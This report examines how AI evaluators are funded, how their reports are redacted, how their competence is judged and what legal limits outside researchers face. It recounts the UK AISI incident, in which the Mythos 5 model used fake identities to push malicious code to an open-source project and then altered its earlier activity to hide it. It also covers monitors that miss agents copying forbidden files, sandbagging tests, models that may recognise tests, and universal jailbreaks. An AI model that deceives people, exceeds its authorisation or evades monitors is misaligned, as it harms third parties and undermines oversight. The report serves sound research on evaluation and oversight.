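These examples show that safeguards are missing, but they don't show that findings were biased. METR published the assessment involving the job-seeking evaluator on the same day as its view that Anthropic might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Still, the checklist could easily cover past and future jobs with one more question. Bak-Coleman's objection that AEF-1 cannot deal with future access is harder to answer, because nearly every evaluator of unreleased models would have to disclose the same dependence.

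On 18 September 2026, the Forum published an open letter calling on all frontier developers to host embedded evaluators. More than 100 people signed at first, and later more than 200. They include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Joy Buolamwini, who led *Gender Shades*. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep editorial control and disclose conflicts. Frontier developers do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and do not make any payment depend on the findings.
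2. **Variety.** Developers host several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to limited redaction, and can speak directly to the developer's board.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators are safe from vindictive lawsuits and can count on funding even after an unflattering report.
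5. **Access.** Evaluators can use what senior employees doing similar risk assessments can use, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The first condition allows a developer to pay its evaluator as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This may be too weak, as Gujarat's auditors show, because even an auditor with a fixed fee may hope for next year's contract. The ban on other business addresses a different danger. Tech Policy Press' plan gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions from consulting for Enron while auditing its accounts. The fourth condition would do the most to make evaluators independent of developers, but the letter does not say who should provide the funding.

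### Separating payment from choice

Most proposals for that funding try to stop the developer from both choosing the evaluator and paying it.

| Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, through a pooled fund | The fund's managers | Cooperation between competitors may break antitrust law, and a voluntary member can leave |
| Developers, through a compulsory levy | A public body | It needs legislation, and the body may come under political or industry pressure |
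| Donors | Evaluators choose their subjects, but developers still control access | The money is unpredictable, and donors have interests of their own |
| Taxpayers | The government | Officials may want a particular answer |
| Insurers, out of developers' premiums | The insurer | A catastrophe could cost more than any insurer can pay |

Tech Policy Press' plan for a pooled fund would have each leading developer contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, partly to reduce the antitrust problem, and would rotate assessors so that none depended on one company for long. The plan could probably start sooner than the other schemes because it requires no new law. But the companies could stop paying if they disliked the results.

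**Levies and government appointment.** The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers, with money from industry fees. This is close to the Gujarat design, except that the fees would be opt-in, so the developers with the most to hide could stay out. A compulsory levy would solve that. The proposal uses private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to partisan influence. But a president who can pressure an agency that tests models could also pressure the agency that assigns the auditors.

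Donations let METR refuse developers' money, but donors can have conflicts too. Bak-Coleman criticizes AEF-1 for not requiring evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage founded to promote audits, also relies on donations. Its donors include an AI insurance company that could benefit if audits became common, as well as current and former employees of frontier developers (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). AVERI does not plan to carry out audits itself, so these ties are less serious than they would be for METR.

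**Insurers.** AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance as an alternative to letting developers choose among licensed private verifiers. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so it has reason to want a strict assessment. Insurers could also act without a new law by requiring an audit before they cover a developer or a business that relies on its models. Insurance should work best for frequent, moderate losses, which give insurers data to learn from. It would work poorly for a global catastrophe, because insurers have no past cases to base a price on and could not pay for all the damage.

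The Gujarat results support paying evaluators from a pooled fund or levy, having someone other than the developer assign them, and having a second team repeat some of the tests. For now, the main obstacle is that a developer can turn away the assigned evaluator unless a law or contract requires it to grant access.

### The dispute over effective altruism

New funding would not change what evaluators believe. Many people in AI safety have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Many of its members think advanced AI could cause human extinction.

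Curi reports that critics have singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for ties to both the movement and the companies they would be checking. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. Some White House officials and AI executives think that existing evaluators are too close to the leading developers. Bak-Coleman argues more broadly that members of the AI Evaluator Forum have substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaires, their foundations and staff changing jobs.

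METR responds that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier developers are well suited to judge what models can do.

Evaluators who fear extinction might exaggerate the danger, while those with friends at the company might play it down. METR's published judgements do not fit either pattern neatly. It has repeatedly called the risk from current models low, but it has also criticised the arguments that developers gave for that conclusion. Shared beliefs are more likely to affect which questions evaluators ask. METR, for example, studies whether developers might lose control of their AI, while a group with different concerns might start with addiction or discrimination.

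Hosting evaluators with different views, as the September letter recommends, would help with this. But the firms available outside the AI safety community have ties of their own. Anthropic is paying Accenture for its evaluation, and the defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for paying clients.

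## Who decides what the public is told?

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still need the developer's permission to publish. Much of what evaluators learn inside a company is confidential, so their contract normally lets the company read the draft and remove parts of it. How much information readers miss depends on the contract's terms, and on whether the evaluator may tell them that something was removed.

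### From finding to publication

Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the Hugging Face attack, gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. After OpenAI commented, the team made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone. OpenAI then limited the public version to 30 verbatim extracts to protect its intellectual property, so the team paraphrased others and marked these with curly brackets.

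Some of these losses are minor. In one paraphrase, "[Excitement]" replaces what an agent wrote when its test of a faked command worked, and in some of the agents' messages, "[large budget]" replaces a figure. A more serious cut removed some context about how OpenAI had trained and used the research model behind most of the attacking agents. A note in the text marks this cut, so readers know what kind of information is missing.

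Edits to emphasis are harder to detect. The team disclosed making some, but readers cannot compare the drafts. The edits may well have been improvements, since a developer often knows when an outsider has misread its data.

| Step | What readers may lose | Can they tell? |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator requests evidence | Anything the developer refuses to provide | Only if the evaluator may report refusals |
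| The evaluator writes a draft | Criticism that the evaluator softens to keep its access | Only if the evaluator admits it |
| The developer comments | Emphasis and tone, as well as real errors | Only by comparing drafts |
| The developer redacts | Evidence, figures and exact wording | Yes, if the text marks each cut |
| The developer approves or vetoes publication | Possibly the whole report | Often not, unless someone had announced the work |
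| The evaluator publishes | Timeliness | Yes, if the report dates the work |

METR's observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 came out 47 days after METR recorded them. Readers can work out the delay because METR gave both dates.

### How a true report can mislead

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a company's monitor detects AI agents copying forbidden files. The evaluator stages 200 attempts, and the monitor catches all 180 by agents working alone but only 10 of the 20 by agents working in teams. The evaluator also notes in its draft that teams do 80% of the company's agent work.

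The company considers how it organises its agents a trade secret, so it removes every mention of teams. The published report correctly states that the monitor caught 190 of 200 attempts, and readers will conclude that it catches 95% of attempts. But if 80% of real attempts came from teams, the monitor would catch only about 60% of all attempts (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50%). The company may not have intended to hide the bad result, because it could not remove the secret without removing the result too.

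A black bar over the missing passage would show readers that the company had cut something. It would help them more if the evaluator could add that the omission makes the monitor look better than it is. The evaluator could say this without revealing how the company organises its agents.

### What each agreement allows

| Agreement | What the developer can keep out | What the evaluator can still tell readers |
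|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood, on the Hugging Face attack | Any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work | Whether OpenAI cut anything important that the text does not mention |
| Transluce at OpenAI | All results on internal-only models; OpenAI can also request cuts to other non-public information | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |
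| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, and some of what employees say | How the cuts affect its conclusions, and which questions it could not assess |
| METR at Anthropic, November 2026 | Non-public information in certain categories, which Anthropic interprets | Its main conclusions about risk, and part of a list of what is missing |

The agreement determines whether a developer can suppress a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo's terms rule this out, according to a statement from Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes, which says OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". That limit may be hard to enforce, because an embarrassing fact about a company's internal systems is usually also confidential. Apollo's right to explain how a cut affects its conclusions probably protects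 readers better, since Apollo does not have to prove why OpenAI wanted the cut.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, except that it may not include results about internal-only models. It can appeal a redaction, but its published terms do not make clear who makes the final decision if the two sides still disagree.

The Hugging Face agreement gave OpenAI more power over what was published than either pilot does. Nearly everything the investigators learned was non-public, so OpenAI could have removed almost any finding, though it let them publish many damaging ones. Anthropic could similarly have vetoed METR's October review, but not the November one.

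An **attestation** is a company's formal statement that something is true. In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI attested to facts that the investigators could not check. In Apollo's pilot, an attestation can also affect what Apollo publishes. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can publish this if it confirms the fact independently, for example from monitoring records, or if OpenAI attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

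This rule is reasonable because the engineer could be mistaken, and readers can rely more on a formal statement than on an anonymous remark. But OpenAI has a lot of control over both ways of confirming the story, because it decides what to attest to and which records Apollo can see.

### The case for confidentiality

Some findings would help attackers if published. METR wrote a 26-page report on its early exercise inside Anthropic, in which it looked for ways to get past the monitoring of AI agents. Anthropic received the report, and some METR staff received a redacted version. METR told the public only that it had found several new vulnerabilities, that some now had fixes, and that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage report. The public has to trust METR's judgement of how serious the vulnerabilities were, but that seems an acceptable drawback while some of them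 can still be exploited.

Confidentiality can also protect people not involved in the evaluation. Wijk and colleagues left out the names of outside services that nobody had publicly connected to the attack. Keeping commercial secrets can also help safety. If Anthropic is right that details of its research methods could help other companies move faster, publishing them could speed up the development that worries evaluators.

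Evaluators can also lose secrets that companies share with them. METR disclosed two notable security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models. The key did not give access to any unreleased model, but a developer could still reasonably want to limit what an evaluator keeps or publishes. Developers would probably show outsiders less if they had no right to redact.

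Some evidence suggests that companies use redactions responsibly. METR (2025) saw the full and public versions of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk and found the cuts justified on balance. METR (2026) also assessed the redactions in the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, using four criteria that included their scope. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February risk report. Such checks are valuable because only someone who has read the missing text can judge whether removing it was fair.

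These arguments support cutting particular facts. They are much weaker grounds for vetoing a whole report or for stopping an evaluator from saying that a cut matters, because an attacker would rarely learn anything useful from that.

### Showing readers what is missing

The simplest remedy is for investigators to state whether the redactions affect their conclusions. At the top of the Hugging Face report, the investigators wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". But a reader with a different question, such as whether OpenAI is likely to build another such model, would care about the missing details of the model's training, even if the investigators could answer their own seven questions without publishing them.

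An evaluator can show readers how its assessment changed by publishing more than one version of its review. METR released both the original and updated versions of its review of Anthropic's February report, with an appendix on the differences. It also promised to update the review again if Anthropic's final changes materially affected METR's opinions.

Transluce's right to report refused requests addresses information withheld before the evaluator's report is written. Without that right, a company could withhold the most worrying records and truthfully say that it had redacted nothing from the report.

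A deadline for review would prevent a developer from delaying publication until a finding no longer matters. OpenAI will receive Transluce's report before release, but Transluce's announcement mentions no time limit for OpenAI's review. A contract could, for example, give the developer 30 days to object and then let the evaluator publish with any disputed passages blacked out.

Some findings will still be too sensitive to publish. The unredacted copy that Transluce will give a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will partly remedy this if the committee is willing to challenge OpenAI's managers, but the public will have little way of knowing whether the committee does challenge them.

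### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees to tell them what to look for. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, asked OpenAI's researchers how the company had assembled the data. Their technical contact at OpenAI, Tomek Korbak, lost his job about five weeks after their report came out.

OpenAI announced on 1 October 2026 that it had parted ways with three employees, who it said had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). Two of the three were Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, and Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI later said that the dismissals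 "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no more specific reason.

The three published their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, including the committee that will receive Transluce's findings. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describe three separate situations:

- Korbak says he tried to follow OpenAI's policies for working with outsiders, which the company was still developing during the investigation.
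- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT staff to remove it. They failed to do so, and she accidentally opened a sensitive message. She says she reported this within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor. He says senior people at OpenAI supported this, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

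They also deny leaking information to a news outlet about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor.

The link between the dismissals and METR comes from Korbak. ABC News reports that he said OpenAI told him, without giving details, that he was being dismissed for the way he communicated with METR. Korbak was METR's contact, and talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI dismissed the three and accuses them of mishandling sensitive information, but it is not established that Korbak gave METR anything he was forbidden to share. The METR explanation also does not cover Wang, whose account concerns an executive's email.

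OpenAI and the researchers disagree most directly about the rules. OpenAI says the three violated "clear policies", while Korbak and colleagues say the policies for the investigation "were being developed in real time". Both could be partly right if OpenAI had clear general rules on confidentiality but had not settled how they applied to outside investigators. Publishing the rules in force that summer would help resolve this without revealing the disputed information.

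The dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three. A company may have legal and personal reasons not to discuss an employee's conduct in public, but staff who don't know what their colleagues did wrong will probably be more cautious with evaluators than the rules require. The three dismissed employees say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. They have an obvious grievance against OpenAI, but their request that it explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups is reasonable whichever side is right.

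They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict evaluators' access. OpenAI included METR in its November pilots, so the first fear has not come true. The pilots offered much less access than OpenAI's chief executive had promised, but there is no public evidence that the dismissals were the reason.

Complaints about secrecy at AI companies predate this dispute. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter arguing that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Embedded evaluation gives employees an approved way to discuss some of those concerns with outsiders. Evaluators cannot request a log they have never heard of, so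 their access depends heavily on whether the people who know about it feel safe enough to mention it.

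## How can anyone tell whether an evaluator is competent?

An evaluator can get the answer wrong even if it takes no money from a developer, sees everything it asks for and publishes freely. Readers usually see only its conclusions and a summary of its methods, and most lack the expertise to judge either.

### The skills an evaluation needs

Testing a frontier model takes several kinds of skill that few people combine. Machine-learning engineers build the test harness and get the model to show its full ability. Specialists in the hazard, such as virologists, hackers or psychologists, know which steps would hold back a dangerous person. Statisticians work out how many trials a conclusion requires. Somebody also has to judge whether the results support the claim based on them, and people who run good experiments are not always good at this.

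Suppose a team of virologists wants to know whether a model helps beginners with a laboratory procedure. They choose a realistic and harmless procedure, recruit 40 beginners and give half of them the model. Eight of the 20 with the model succeed, compared with four of the 20 without it. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance, so the team reports that it found no significant effect. The developer then writes in its system card that the model does not help beginners.

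But the success rate doubled in this trial. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of about 48, so the result is consistent with the model being useless or very helpful. If the model really does raise the success rate from 20% to 40%, a trial of this size would miss the effect about seven times in ten. To detect it 80% of the time, the team would need about 80 beginners in each group. The biology was sound, but nobody on the team had calculated how many participants they needed.

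A team of engineers could make the opposite mistake and measure something harmless very precisely, for example by running thousands of automated trials on textbook questions that any beginner could look up.

### The British institute's test of July 2026

UK AISI has tested hacking ability for longer than most evaluators, but one of its tests went badly wrong. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network for hacking tests, with an existing one. It ran seven models a total of 122 times and asked each agent to solve a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. To measure the most the models could do, it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that internet access was standard in the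 institute's hacking tests at the time.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours. The maintainer refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

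The behaviour began on 25 July, when there was no live monitoring of the agents. On 28 July, general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and the institute stopped every run within an hour.

The institute blames its own set-up as well as the model. It had misconfigured some prompts, which made the task falsely appear impossible to solve within the agent's limits. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models, and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The faulty prompts are only part of the explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

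The institute's staff were evidently good at drawing out what a model could do, but they failed to contain the model. Evaluators therefore also need to be able to run tests safely, which others have had trouble doing. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces a series of public disclosures by its customers to one faulty test scenario, which shows how one popular evaluator's mistake can affect several developers.

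Anthropic and the institute each examined how Anthropic's model behaved, but neither review was an outside check on the institute's conduct. In August the institute said it intended to work with METR on an independent review and was still settling the scope. No results were public by early December, so outsiders have only the institute's word that it found every unauthorised action. Commenting on the case in *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, was more critical of the companies than of independent evaluators, but said that everyone doing this work needs to understand that the models are "relentlessly proactive".

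The public record mostly reflects well on AISI. It published its account a week after discovering the problem. It told OpenAI only the day before publishing, though it may have needed most of that week to find the run involving OpenAI's model. It also paused its riskiest hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most testing around 1 October, after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

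### How far experts agree

If competent evaluators usually agreed, an unusual answer would be a warning sign. Public comparisons of separate evaluators on the same frontier model are rare, but the July incident produced one. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognise tests more often, and only improved training would mean that the newer models are safer.

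Evaluators can also get different results from the same transcripts. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the institute's test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that it is in a simulation. An evaluator who discarded those runs would report a much better-behaved model than one who counted them.

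Agreement on judgement calls is easier to measure. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked 10 AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 on a scale of 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then compared proposals two at a time to see how often a researcher preferred the same one as researchers from the other discussion pair. Guessing would produce agreement half the time.

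| Judgements compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| After discussion, where the researcher felt strongly confident | 68% |
| The 92 pairs in the final benchmark | 77% |

The final benchmark includes only pairs that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. The 77% figure is useful as a human score for AI models to match (the best model reached 60%), but it describes cases that Baig and colleagues selected because experts were likely to agree on them. Across all the proposals, the experts agreed barely more often than chance. Discussion alone did not help, although it seems to have made the confident judgements more reliable.

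The rate at which researchers agree gives a rough estimate of their accuracy. If one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability *q*, then two researchers agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Agreement of 53% implies that each is right about 62% of the time, and 77% implies about 87%. If the researchers tend to make the same mistakes, they are less accurate than this, because shared mistakes also raise agreement.

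These experts may have been able to do better. They had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that the experts had about 10 minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. More time would help where they disagreed because someone had misread a proposal, but it would help less where they had different views about how well a technique would work. Choosing research also differs from evaluating a model. Experts can easily agree on whether an agent found a hidden file, so the result is most relevant to open-ended judgements, such as whether a risk report's argument is convincing.

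### Who can do this work

Few public figures show how many people can do this work. METR and Apollo Research each have six people working inside one developer, and a larger team would be hard to find. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, from MATS, a fellowship for AI safety researchers, gives some idea of the training pipeline. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. For summer 2026, about 600 applicants reached the third stage of selection for its empirical research alone. Many people want to enter the field, but it has few experienced researchers to train them.

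Funding is limited too. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, warned that tests of dangerous capabilities were not on track to play the role people expected of them. It offered grants, typically of $200,000 to $5 million. A $200,000 grant would have covered only about half the computing cost of the Hugging Face inquiry.

Companies also compete with evaluators for the same people. UK AISI pays less than the private sector, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical talent into government. They call its technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching the staff. People move in both directions between evaluators and developers.

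Most of the best-known evaluators are in the United States and Britain. In November 2026 Adan and colleagues published a framework for analysing who can evaluate AI independently. It separates control over a test's design from control over its infrastructure, which includes computers, data, funding and access to models. They applied it to 12 African evaluation projects and to three joint tests by an international network of government institutes. In each joint test, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. None of the African teams that designed a test without controlling its infrastructure achieved more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations figure that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing power.

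This concentration tends to persist, because a team that never runs the models cannot show that it would run them well. It also leaves out knowledge that the leading institutes lack. The framework distinguishes a test's technical quality from its fit with the place it is meant to describe. A London team could run a technically perfect test of whether a model helps with fraud and still miss how fraudsters in Nairobi operate. Even a well-equipped institute can depend on others' infrastructure. UK AISI lost early access to new models for 17 days in the autumn of 2026, after the White House asked developers to wait for American reviews.

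### Five ways to check an evaluator

A useful comparison is whether each method would have caught the virologists' mistake or the British institute's.

| Method | The virologists' small trial | UK AISI's July test |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Only if the standard required a calculation of sample size | Probably not, because its set-up was common practice |
| Trial tasks with known answers | Yes, if the team tried its method on a model known to help beginners | Only if the task tempted agents to leave the test |
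| Replication | Perhaps, though another trial of the same size would probably miss the effect too | Perhaps, but repeating the test could have repeated the danger |
| Published methods | Yes, because any statistician could see the problem | Only if somebody had read and questioned the set-up beforehand |
| Several evaluators at once | Yes, if one of them included a good statistician | Only if they set up their tests differently |

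**Accreditation** works best for settled matters, such as whether an evaluator isolates its test machines and keeps complete logs. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI help define requirements for British firms, and that UKAS, the national accreditation body, certify firms that meet them. An evaluator's judgement is harder to accredit. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that most standards for managing AI risk predate frontier AI, and that there is no stable scientific consensus on it. The July test shows the danger of accrediting too early. An inspector who visited the institute in June and compared it with its peers would probably have approved open internet access.

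OpenAI plans to bring together government institutes, evaluators and other developers to agree on practices for high-risk tests. Developers can contribute a lot on containment because they have had similar accidents, but evaluators should be wary of letting the companies they test write the rules.

**Trial tasks** measure skill more directly. The sandbagging exercise by Taylor and colleagues was a trial task because the researchers knew the right answers. An accreditor could give every evaluator ten models, some with a hidden fault. A team that only guessed would classify at least eight correctly about 5% of the time, so ten is roughly the smallest useful number. A planted fault may be easier or harder to find than one that arises naturally, so the accreditor would have to check whether good scores predict good work. MATS ran a similar check on its own test of research judgement, which about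 394 applicants took, by comparing scores with applicants' later rankings.

Publishing methods takes little effort and lets strangers find mistakes. A reader of *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* noticed a figure showing that Claude Haiku 4.5 had memorised a paper that came out in December 2025, although the model was released that October. Evaluators who keep their test questions private can still publish the procedure and the code. UK AISI's free testing software, Inspect, makes this easier because evaluators in several countries already use it, but a bug in Inspect could affect all of their results.

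Replication and using several evaluators both depend on the teams making different mistakes. If each researcher in TASTE was right 62% of the time and they made their errors independently, a majority vote of three would be right about 68% of the time. On the selected pairs, a majority vote would raise accuracy from 87% to about 95%. These gains disappear if all three make the same errors, which is a real risk because many people in the field trained together and use the same tools. A somewhat less skilled evaluator from a different background may therefore add more than another from the same circle.

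### Is access evidence?

Developers have begun to promise outsiders much deeper access, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to ensure that the results are useful. When an evaluator reports that it spent months inside a company and considers the risk low, readers learn only that a capable team looked and was not alarmed. A second team with the same access might use other methods and be alarmed, and the low agreement in TASTE suggests this could happen often. Readers have to take less on trust if others can repeat the method.

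But some findings do not need repeating, because a single well-documented transcript proves that a model can do something. Nobody could responsibly repeat the July incident on the live internet, yet it is strong evidence that Mythos 5 will sometimes deceive real people to finish a task. Evaluators need a repeatable method to show how often a model does this, whether a later model is better, or that a fault is absent. Järviniemi and colleagues made some of these questions testable by rebuilding the incident as a simulation.

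Evaluators inside companies could apply the same distinction. If they discover that a monitor was switched off, a copy of the record is enough evidence. If they conclude that monitoring catches most misbehaviour, they should explain how they chose the cases, and store the cases and code where another team with the same access can rerun the test. Even if this material is too confidential to publish, a second evaluator could still be given access to it.

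## What can researchers do without the developer's permission?

Uninvited researchers choose their own questions and can keep working after a model's release, when some harms first become visible. Invited evaluators mostly study questions the developer has agreed to, and many finish before the public starts using the model. A short test before release can easily miss a rare failure that happens many times a day once millions of people use the model.

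Outsiders also think of tests that a company's staff may not. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists attacks that outside researchers found against products already on the market. Some use less widely used languages, some rely on ordinary persuasion, and some remove a model's safeguards through the developer's own fine-tuning service.

### Studying a product from outside

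The simplest method is to use the product as a customer would, as the *Gender Shades* researchers did. This has the limits of all black-box testing, but it tests the product people use. If a model's weights are public, researchers can instead run their own copy, which nobody can change or withdraw during a study. Longpre and colleagues found that most independent research was on OpenAI's models, which were popular and easy to reach, and on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could attack without risking an account. Other companies' models may therefore get less scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their safety.

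Researchers can study real users by asking volunteers to donate their chat histories, or by analyzing what people write about chatbots in public, as in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026). They can also open accounts and pose as a particular kind of user, such as an unhappy 14-year-old. If the chatbot encouraged self-harm in 5 of 50 such conversations, this would show that it can do so, but not that it does so with 10% of teenagers, because the researchers wrote the teenager's side. Donated chats are better evidence of how often this happens, although the people harmed most may be the least likely to donate.

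Outsiders normally can't see what a chatbot produces for other people. xAI's chatbot, Grok, was an exception because it answered requests publicly on the social network X. Around the end of 2025, users were asking it to undress women and children in photographs. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) cite a *Wired* report of at least 20,000 images between 25 December and early January. They do not explain how *Wired* counted, so the figure is only a rough guide to the scale. They also compared xAI's terms of service with those of four other developers. xAI's terms covered the images of children but had no specific rule against making sexual images of adults without their consent. Users apparently noticed the problem before the company found it through its own checks.

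A second example is the search for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that one of them tried combinations of simple, publicly available techniques on four frontier models and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the models. Developers already pay specialists to look for these jailbreaks, so it is worrying that simple methods still worked.

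### Terms of service, bans and lawsuits

Much of this work breaks the developers' terms of service. Davidson and colleagues compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI clause by clause in November 2025 and found that all five prohibit abuse of the platform, which often includes bypassing its guardrails. They conclude that this rules out red-teaming, even for research. Other clauses affect researchers who aren't trying to bypass guardrails. Anthropic bans most uses of its models to infer people's emotions, a common method in social science. OpenAI requires its approval for work on national security, but Davidson and colleagues found no direct link for requesting it. They did not interview anyone affected, so their comparison does not show how often companies enforce these terms.

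Developers can enforce these terms by suspending accounts. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers can't judge whether the suspensions were fair. They describe one case, in which an artist, evidently their co-author Reid Southen, investigated whether Midjourney's image generator plagiarised existing work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Its terms also warned that if users knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

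Two American laws could allow a company to sue a researcher who breaches its terms. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who use a company's computers without authorisation or beyond what it authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers people who get round a technical barrier protecting copyrighted work. It is unclear how either law applies to a jailbreak. Both can also lead to criminal charges, although since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to charge researchers for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop companies from suing, and it may not protect someone who tests a chatbot for bias. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, point out that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but has not done the same for AI safety research.

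The cases at AI companies that Longpre and colleagues describe are mostly suspensions, not lawsuits against safety researchers. The closest case to a legal attack was OpenAI's argument, after *The New York Times* sued it over copyright, that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. But researchers may give up a project before anyone sues. In 2023, more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X because they feared that Elon Musk might sue them. In 2021, Facebook shut down access for New York University's Ad Observatory, which collected advertisements from volunteers' browsers. AI developers could respond the same way to a study of chatbots based on donated conversations.

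### Protection from lawsuits and from suspension

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers promise not to sue researchers over their work and, separately, not to close their accounts for it, because losing an account can end a project even without a lawsuit.

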